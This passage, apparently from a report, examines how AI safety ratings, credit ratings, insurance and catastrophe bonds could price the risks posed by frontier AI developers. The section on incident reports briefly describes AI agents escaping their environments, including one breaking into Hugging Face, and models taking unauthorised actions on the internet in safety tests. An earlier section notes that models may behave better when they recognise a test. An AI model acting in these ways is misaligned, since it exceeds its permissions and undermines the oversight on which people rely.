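*Anthropic labeled 'high risk' as investors' concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026), published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, reported that researchers and investors were raising concerns about the company's ESG risks. The shares still closed their first day 17% above the offer price. One company's first day of trading can't show whether a better rating would have raised the price further.

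### How the safety indices reach a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine developers for 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

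Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. Since the domains count equally, an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If the indicators within each domain had equal weight, each of the four for existential safety would make up about 4.2% of the total score, and each of the ten for information sharing about 1.7%.

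Anthropic got the highest safety grade, a C+, and three developers failed. No developer got more than a D+ for existential safety. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, which was 0.02 points below the cutoff for a C+. If a lender charged 25 basis points more on a $15 billion credit line for each lower grade, missing the C+ by 0.02 points would cost the borrower $37.5 million a year.

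Ranks can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its previous edition on 8 November 2025 and for its latest on 3 June 2026. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute publishes two editions a year, so the grade of a company that issued a ten-year bond could change about twenty times before the bond matured.

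SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored only twelve developers' published policies for handling catastrophic risks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used 65 criteria, weighted by importance, in four equal groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

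The overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy on which its score was based, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July. Every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. None published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified, so lenders can't get these figures from the developers.

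Raters sometimes rank the developers in different orders. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scope, since they count only explicit commitments in the policies, while other raters also count research and technical reports. Scope can't explain every disagreement, because the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-) on safety frameworks, even though the Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for that domain.

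### Silicon Boundaries and the carbon bubble

The safety indices grade a developer's precautions, whereas the Silicon Boundaries framework is about how much AI society can absorb. It adapts the idea of a carbon bubble. In 2011 the think tank Carbon Tracker estimated that burning the world's known fossil-fuel reserves would release about 2,795 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. To have a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C, the world could emit only about 565 billion tonnes by 2050. If governments enforced that limit, about four-fifths of the reserves would have to stay in the ground, and the companies that owned them would be worth less than investors thought.

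Thomä and Caldecott call the AI equivalent a "Silicon Bubble". This is computing capacity that companies plan to build but society may not let them use fully. They cite a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion in data-centre spending from 2025 to 2028.

A silicon boundary is a threshold beyond which the benefits of AI and related technologies no longer outweigh their contribution to social instability. The framework lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, including shared reality, political stability, health and the environment. Thomä and Caldecott also separate the risk that AI investments lose value from the risk that AI harms society. They combine the two risks in a grid of four scenarios, adapted from the one central banks use for climate.

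| Scenario | Risk to investments | Risk to society | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldilocks | Low | Low | The benefits of AI more than make up for the harm |
| Luddite | High | Low | Regulation, public backlash and poor economics hold AI back |
| Gilded Cage | Low | High | AI spreads and does serious harm, but the technology sector prospers |
| Icarus | High | High | Serious harm and investment losses arrive together |

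In the Gilded Cage scenario, developers repay their lenders while other people suffer, so bond spreads could stay low. In the Luddite scenario, lenders lose money because society has protected itself. If an investor thought all four scenarios equally likely, a warning that AI was about to harm society would not change their forecast of losses on AI debt.

In November 2026 the two researchers applied the framework to Anthropic. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, reports that the company's business directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. Anthropic's record may ease pressure on 4 of them, may add pressure on 8 and is mixed on the other 8.

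Caldecott counts Anthropic's refusal of certain military uses in its favour, along with its safeguards against helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Two of its outside evaluators, METR and SecureBio, are allowed to publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although it can require them to remove some details. On the negative side, Anthropic's computing commitments give it an incentive to sell enough AI use to fill the capacity, and its AI agents may displace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs.

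An investor could use this list to question Anthropic's managers, but it doesn't produce a score. A simple count gives every boundary equal weight, though help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than news sites losing some visitors. Thomä and Caldecott are still working on usable thresholds. One of their diagrams shows a limit of 1.5°C for climate and question marks for AI. They also think the boundaries can move, since better regulation or training could let society absorb more AI safely.

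### Do safer developers have better credit?

If credit analysts already took safety into account, safer developers would tend to have better credit ratings. The table compares developers' safety and credit ratings, using the credit rating of whichever company would borrow the money, so Alphabet's appears beside Google DeepMind. The developer that the index lists as xAI is now SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Its parent is SpaceX, which GlobalCapital reports is rated Baa1 by Moody's, BBB+ by S&P and BBB by Fitch. Anthropic's rating comes from KBRA, and the others are S&P's ratings at the end of 2025.

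| Developer | Safety grade and score, July 2026 | SaferAI score, 2025 | Borrower's credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | BB+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | None known |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | AA+ (Alphabet) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | AA- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | – | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | – | A+ (Alibaba) |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | 16% | BBB+ (SpaceX) |
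| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | – | None known |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | None known |

Only five developers have both a safety grade and a credit rating. From best to worst on safety, they are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and SpaceXAI. Anthropic ranks last on credit, and the other four keep the same order. The rank correlation between the two orders, which runs from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other, is 0 for all five developers and 1 without Anthropic.

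A result that depends so heavily on one company can't show whether credit analysts consider safety. With five companies, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Most of these credit ratings also reflect other businesses, such as Alphabet's search advertising and SpaceX's rockets. GlobalCapital points out that SpaceX was losing money when it received its investment-grade ratings, but had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities. A fairer test would compare developers that earn nearly all their income from AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if OpenAI gets a rating, the safety and credit rankings of just two companies would have a 50% chance of matching by luck.

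### What a lender still needs

To use a safety rating, a lender has to know what event it is meant to predict. An accident that kills many people is only a minor problem for lenders if the developer stays solvent, while new restrictions could bankrupt a careful developer that has never had an accident. For lenders, the event might be a default within a year caused by damages, fines or restrictions that follow an AI accident, which neither safety index is designed to predict.

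The lender then needs a probability. Suppose developers face an average yearly chance of ruin of 0.5%, and the less safe half are twice as likely to be ruined as the safer half. Their chances would be about 0.67% and 0.33%. If lenders recover 40% after a default, they should charge the less safe half 40 basis points and the safer half 20. Lenders can't work out from a grade alone that the risk is twice as high, or that the average is 0.5%. Researchers are still working on how to estimate such figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents an agenda of open questions, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts.

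Mistakes by the rater would shrink the gap in interest rates. If a quarter of the developers in each half were there by mistake, a lender who knew this would charge about 35 basis points for a bad grade and 25 for a good one. The gap would fall from 20 basis points to 10. If the rater did no better than chance, the gap would disappear.

Lenders can't easily tell how often a rater is wrong, but disagreement is a clue, since two raters who contradict each other can't both be right. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies, including Sustainalytics. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation above 0.9. SpaceX's credit ratings from the three main agencies are within one step of each other, even though few companies resemble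 it.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings to measurement, where agencies assessed the same attribute differently. Another 38% came from scope, where some agencies included attributes that others left out. The remaining 6% came from differences in how agencies weighted the attributes. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it higher on individual attributes.

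If AI safety ratings resemble ESG ratings in this respect, a standard set of weights would help very little. Raters would need to agree on what to measure and how. The two safety indices rank the five developers they both cover in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. This agreement is encouraging, but the indices are not independent, because the institute borrowed criteria and evidence from SaferAI.

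Carbon emissions are easier to rate than AI safety. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number of tonnes. Emissions from different plants can also be added together, whereas a good whistleblowing policy can't offset a weak defence against biological misuse. Officials can estimate a plant's emissions before it runs. Caldecott reports that a gas-engine campus in West Virginia, reportedly meant for Anthropic, has a proposed permit for up to about 11 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. But a common unit only helps if companies report their figures, and Caldecott found none for Anthropic's own energy use, water use or emissions in its publications or its share filing.

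Lenders would also want evidence that past safety ratings had been accurate. S&P can compare its grades with defaults since 1981 among thousands of companies. The safety index covers nine developers, so ten years of grades would provide 90 company-years of evidence. If each developer had a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin, there would be a 64% chance of seeing no ruin in those ten years. If the yearly chance were 2%, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing none. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was no more than 0.5% would take about 66 years without a case among the nine developers.

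Raters could test their grades sooner on smaller, more frequent incidents, but these may have different causes from catastrophes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. That record covered hazards such as falls and was little evidence that the well was under control.

### Who pays the rater

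Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, which gives agencies a reason to please them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied the 1970s, when Moody's had begun to charge borrowers and S&P still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. When S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. GlobalCapital compares the pressure to rate AI companies generously with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave high grades to securities backed by poor mortgages.

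A rater can be independent of AI developers without being neutral. Developers don't pay the Future of Life Institute for their grades, but one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of twelve, with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's is justified.

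Developers may soon pay many more safety assessors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI were already expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

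A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories in an experiment. A central fund paid these auditors, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Regulators could pay AI auditors from a similar fund, but rechecking their work would be harder because evaluators have no agreed way to measure how safe a model is.

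### Gaming, silence and candour

Developers could raise some grades without making their systems safer. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice from every rival's framework would score 51%, almost three times the median. They check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed, so a developer could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. It could also break its promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

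The Future of Life Institute's index relies on its experts' discretion, so developers can't look up the points for each action. This makes the index harder to game, but it also gives developers less guidance on how to improve. The Bank of England's bond purchases had a similar drawback, because investors couldn't work out the Bank's hidden climate scores.

Testing how models behave is another way to discourage empty promises. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that rates how models act as autonomous agents. Its ratings varied widely, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had the worst results. A developer can't improve such a result by rewriting a policy, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use.

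Raters also depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It sent all nine developers a survey, and the five that replied took the top five places. Careful developers may be more willing to reply, but replying also gave the experts more evidence they could give credit for, and is itself one of the indicators. xAI, which fell three places, had skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition.

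Disclosure is much rarer among Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine companies. Researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only 9 of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private.

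A lender could assume the worst about any developer that publishes nothing about its safety, which would give safe developers a reason to publish. This works only if publishing costs little and carries little risk, and both Anthropic's prospectus and California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that a developer's disclosures can be used against it in court. A developer might reasonably accept a worse rating rather than give potential plaintiffs evidence.

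Raters can also penalise candour by counting incidents. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 tests and reports 80 failures, while another runs 100 tests and reports 10. The second developer reports fewer failures, but its systems fail more often, in 10% of tests rather than 8%. Raters can correct for this only if both developers report how many tests they ran and use the same definition of a failure.

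The Future of Life Institute partly deals with the problem by recording both that an incident happened and how well the company responded. US aviation regulators go further. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty. Lenders could use a similar approach by leaving a developer's interest rate unchanged when it reports an incident promptly and raising the rate when outsiders discover one first.

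## Insurers pricing AI losses without a loss history

A lender can leave AI accidents out of its default model, but an insurer that covers them has to price the risk. If insurers had found a way to estimate the chance of a ruinous accident, lenders could use the same estimate to set a spread. Most insurers have so far avoided making that estimate by limiting what they cover.

### Covered, unstated and excluded losses

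An insurance policy can explicitly cover an AI loss, exclude it or not mention it. Insurers call the last case "silent" cover, and payment then depends on how a court reads wording that predates the technology. If a fake video of a chief executive persuades an employee to send money to a criminal, a crime policy might pay, or the insurer might object that the employee sent the money willingly.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses as they stood in May 2026. It identified a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations.

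| Insurers' position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unstated | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7% figure overstates how much AI risk businesses have insured. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, although the contract may cover less, and they treat the figure as an upper bound. They also weighted all 26 products equally, although 14 were AI policies or add-ons, which far fewer businesses hold than standard cyber policies.

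Ordinary business insurance seems to offer much less cover for AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces a table by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body. The table shows how eight common types of corporate policy treat 14 AI risks. Insurers covered 13 of the 112 combinations, offered limited cover for 9 and excluded the other 90.

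The insurance on offer doesn't match the most common losses. In later work, Leung and colleagues matched the threats they studied to 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in a system's training data, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

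AI exclusions are spreading in corporate insurance. By April 2026, more than 60 insurers had asked US state insurance commissioners to let them exclude AI damage from their policies, and the commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could lose its cover under that wording because a plaintiff mentioned AI, whether or not AI caused the harm. Some insurers may never use the exclusions they have filed, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market could grow as it did for cyberattacks.

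Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover the lawsuits they face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, one-fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. Specialist AI insurers offer each customer at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so much of the loss from a faulty system falls on the company that used it. This limit lowers the risk to OpenAI's lenders but doesn't make the system safer.

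### What a clean record can show

None of the specialist AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied had a published claims record, and two of the main sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been selling policies for less than two years. There are no past claims for an AI catastrophe.

Suppose seven developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, which makes 28 developer-years. If each developer's yearly chance of one is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^28. An analyst who wants 95% confidence can rule out only the values of *p* that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely:

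**(1 − p)^28 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/28) ≈ 10.1%**

At 40% recovery, the expected loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about 610 basis points a year.

To choose a single figure, the analyst has to start with an assumption about *p*. One standard neutral assumption is that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the record comes in. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary accident and one imaginary clean year to the data, so the average is 1/30, or 3.3%. Another, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised, gives more weight to values near 0 and 100%. This is like adding half an accident and half a clean year, so the average is 0.5/29, or 1.7%. The expected losses are 200 and 103 basis points a year, a difference of about $580 million a year on $60 billion of debt.

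An analyst with a firmer opinion would learn even less from the record. Someone who started at 0.5%, and held that view as strongly as if they had seen one accident in 200 developer-years, would now estimate 1/228, or 0.44%. The charge would fall from 30 basis points to 26, so nearly all of the price would still come from the starting assumption.

More data would be slow to settle the matter. After ten more years without a catastrophe at the same seven developers, the two neutral assumptions would give 1% and 0.5%, still a factor of two apart. A single catastrophe in the 29th developer-year would bring them proportionally closer, at 6.5% and 5%.

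Even these figures overstate how informative the record is, because they assume that AI systems stay the same and that developers fail independently. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. A year without losses on an older system may therefore be weak evidence about its successor. If only the latest year counts, the record shrinks to seven developer-years. The full record is closer to four years of data on a single industry if one flaw would hit all seven developers at once.

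| What the record amounts to | Highest yearly chance (95% bound) | Averages under the two assumptions | Expected loss at 40% recovery (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 separate developer-years | 10% | 1.7% and 3.3% | 103 and 200 |
| 7 developer-years, latest systems only | 35% | 6.3% and 11.1% | 375 and 667 |
| 4 industry-years, one flaw hits all | 53% | 10% and 16.7% | 600 and 1,000 |

The last two rows are extreme cases, not forecasts, and they show how much a price can change before anyone has had an accident.

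A shared flaw is a problem even for insurers that know the right probability of a claim. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $10 million of cover each, and each business has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. The expected cost is $100 million a year, so the insurer charges $200 million a year. If the businesses fail independently, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If they all rely on one AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% yearly chance of owing $10 billion, which is 50 years of premiums. Three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so this danger is realistic. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers an insurer's losses when one model's failure hits many of its customers.

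### What other insurers use in place of past claims

Insurers have priced rare disasters before. When US companies first considered building nuclear power stations, they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers then combined their capital in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company would bear all the losses from an accident.

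According to Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the pool's nuclear engineers inspect each plant and calculate an "Engineering Rating Factor" that can add a surcharge to the premium. The factor correlates with the findings of the US nuclear regulator and with the industry's own safety index. This is the closest precedent for using an AI safety rating to set a price, but the engineers can enter the plant, and the insurers lose money if the rating is wrong.

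The pool seems to have judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while the latest government estimate had been one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those rates mean one accident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. A 1992 study of actual events at plants found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, the 1981 study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so insurers may already have had one accident to learn from. Premiums also include a margin for costs and profit, which can make the implied risk look higher.

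Engineers usually estimate such risks by multiplying the chances that successive safeguards fail. If a pump and its backup each fail on one occasion in 100, multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance that both fail at once. But if a tenth of the pump's failures come from floods that also disable the backup, the true chance is about 11 times as high. An AI developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another could underestimate its risk in the same way, because both copies may share a weakness.

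Cyber insurers had claims to work with, but attackers' methods kept changing. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. They also model scenarios, one of which put the insured cost of a US cyber catastrophe in 2019 at $23.8 billion. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, partly because their policies exclude or cap many of the worst cases.

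A profitable insurance market can still do little for safety. CSIS summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements unevenly. An insurer can set the right average premium while charging careful and careless customers much the same. For a safety rating to affect the cost of capital, investors must also price the differences between developers correctly.

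Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers handle dangers they have identified fairly well, even when the odds are very uncertain, but fail with those they never considered.

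The US Treasury now makes terrorism insurers consider specific attacks. In its 2024 exercise they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this routinely for frontier AI. One group would write detailed disaster scenarios, and underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would stay independent, which should make it harder for a vivid story to pass for a likely one. In the authors' simplest model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each disaster:

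**X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N**

*N* is the number of disasters and each *Z* is the cost of one. If the costs don't depend on how many disasters happen, the expected yearly loss is the average number a year times the average cost. A power-grid failure with a 0.2% yearly chance and a cost of $50 billion would add $100 million to the expected yearly loss. Leaving that scenario out gives it a probability of zero. But the Treasury's exercise supplies only the cost. For AI, the probability would still be a judgement, as it is in the European climate models.

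Tests can also supply the probability of small, frequent AI failures. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the lack of past claims matters less than the speed of change, because an insurer can test a live AI system far more cheaply than a reactor. Suppose a customer-service system makes a costly mistake in 2 of every 10,000 test conversations, and the average mistake costs $500. At a million conversations a year, the expected annual loss is $100,000. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a related product that pays if a system misses an accuracy target agreed with the customer. Insurers can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe this way because they can't observe one often enough in tests.

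### When insurance would make developers safer

Insurance can also make an accident more likely, because a developer that expects someone else to pay has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where companies were already taking too little care and the insurer has strong reasons to correct them.

Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition. Developers are racing for market share and can copy each other's safety research without paying for it. An accident at one company would damage every developer's reputation, but each would prefer the others to pay to prevent it. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters.

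The second condition depends on the law and on who sells the insurance. If victims have to prove negligence, an insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers instead of preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout therefore favours liability without proof of fault for AI catastrophes. Insurers also put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones. And they invest more in safety when they have no competitors, because a competitor could offer a lower price to a customer they had already made safer.

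Few developers would buy catastrophe cover by choice, so Trout proposes making it compulsory, but only for a narrow set of companies and harms.

| | Compulsory cover likely to achieve little | Compulsory cover that Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
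| Size of each policy | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can sell it | Almost anyone, including an insurer the developer owns | Independent insurers with high financial-strength ratings |

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. Trout expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or make insurers form a pool like the one for nuclear risk.

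Those quotes come from people who know very little about the risk. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. At 50%, a premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured implies an expected loss of 3% to 5%. If every claim used up the whole policy, the yearly chance of a claim would be 3% to 5%, close to the 3.3% estimated from 28 clean developer-years by assuming that all probabilities are equally likely beforehand.

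A lender couldn't copy the insurer's figure, even if it were accurate. A $2 billion claim would be less than 0.2% of Anthropic's market value at the end of November 2026, and the lender needs to know the chance of a loss hundreds of times larger. The premium of $120 million to $200 million a year would also be too small to change the plans of a company that size. The insurer's power would come from its conditions, because a developer that by law needs cover to operate would have to accept the inspections and safeguards the insurer demands.

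Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell safe developers from unsafe ones well enough to reward safety. Trout accepts that pricing may be crude but argues that premiums based on a developer's size and the scale of its deployments would still discourage it from expanding too fast. That would slow the whole industry without giving any developer a reason to be safer than its rivals. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring such insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research.

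Private insurers can cover only a small part of the largest losses. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In 2025 a sudden bill of that size could plausibly have bankrupted most AI start-ups, but Anthropic has since raised six times as much in a share sale. If an accident did $5 trillion of harm, $20 billion would cover 0.4% of victims' losses. The spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion in 2023, would cover 22%, and insurers also need that money for fires and storms.

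CSIS recommends sharing larger losses in layers, as the nuclear industry does. In the figures it cites from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, a fund that the industry pays for would cover the next tens of billions, and the federal government would back both. Catastrophe bonds could add some capacity from investors.

The government's layer matters most for the price of capital. If the government charges nothing for it, taxpayers subsidise the risk and developers' spreads look too low. Trout suggests the government could charge risk-based premiums. For a 0.1% yearly chance of $5 trillion in harm, a fair premium would be about $5 billion a year, though officials would have to estimate the 0.1% without a loss history. The developer would pay before any accident, so limited liability would not cap its share of the cost as it does after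 a bankruptcy.

### How far incident reports could fill the gap

In 2026 insurers got data on actual AI incidents, which is more useful than a record with no incidents. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Meta disclosed a similar escape. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or 8%, with a 95% range of about 4.5% to 14%. This estimate is much more precise than any for catastrophes, because the institute observed the event ten times and also counted the runs without it.

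These figures describe test conditions, and CSIS notes that none of the summer's escapes did substantial harm in the real world. To price the risk, an insurer also needs to know the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has 20 serious incidents a year. If one in 1,000 would be ruinous, its yearly chance of ruin is about 2%, and lenders who expect to recover 40% of their money should charge 120 basis points for the risk. If the share is one in 10,000, they should charge 12 basis points. Insurers would need to see about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the ruinous share is no higher than one in 1,000. A single developer with 20 incidents a year would take 150 years to produce that many.

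A national database would collect incident data faster. CSIS proposes one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and confidentially, as pilots do to NASA. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, a requirement that would probably take an act of Congress. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Support for better incident data is unusually broad, and includes insurers, Schwarcz and Wolff, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

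The database would help most with ordinary business losses, such as a wrong medical code or a payment on a fraudulent invoice. These are common enough for insurers to estimate their frequency, and their costs soon become known. The database would also need to record how much companies use AI, because an insurer that saw only a rising incident count could conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous to use, even if use was growing faster than incidents. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before, but business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300%. On those figures, incidents per dollar spent fell by about 60%, though the comparison is rough because many incidents involve other kinds of AI.

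Confidentiality would limit the database's effect on the price of capital. Companies are more likely to report if nobody can identify them, but anonymous reports show only how risky the industry is on average. An investor who wants to charge an unsafe developer more has to know which developer had the incidents. CSIS also proposes protecting the compulsory reports from lawsuits and public-records requests, which could keep lenders from seeing them too.

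An insurer can get the missing details through its contract with the developer. It can require prompt incident reports as a condition of cover, ask how many tests and deployments the incidents came from, and insist on an independent investigation before it pays a large claim. If the law required frontier developers to buy cover from one mutual or pool, that insurer would have comparable records for all of them. Lenders could then learn something from the premiums it charged each developer, even if the records stayed private.

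## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds

Insurers don't have enough capital to cover the largest AI losses, but investors as a whole have far more. A catastrophe bond lets a company buy cover from those investors, who lose some or all of the money they put in if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have used such bonds since the mid-1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. The market passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026, according to Evans's *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (2026). Two recent proposals would adapt these bonds for AI developers.

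### How a catastrophe bond works

The company that wants cover is the sponsor, and the arrangement has five steps:

1. The sponsor sets up a separate company, a special purpose vehicle, which sells the bond to investors.
2. The vehicle keeps the investors' money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The sponsor pays investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. They also receive the interest on the collateral.
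4. If the trigger event happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to cover the losses.
5. If the bond matures without a trigger event, investors get their money back.

A three-year bond of $100 million might have a 10% coupon and a 2% yearly chance of a total loss. The sponsor pays investors $10 million a year. Their expected loss is $2 million a year, which leaves $8 million as their reward for taking the risk. The chance that they lose everything within the three years is about 6%.

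The collateral is in place before the disaster, and the sponsor can't spend it or lose it to other creditors. A developer's bankruptcy would therefore not reduce the payout, which could be as large as the bond's full principal.

### What investors charge for cyber risk

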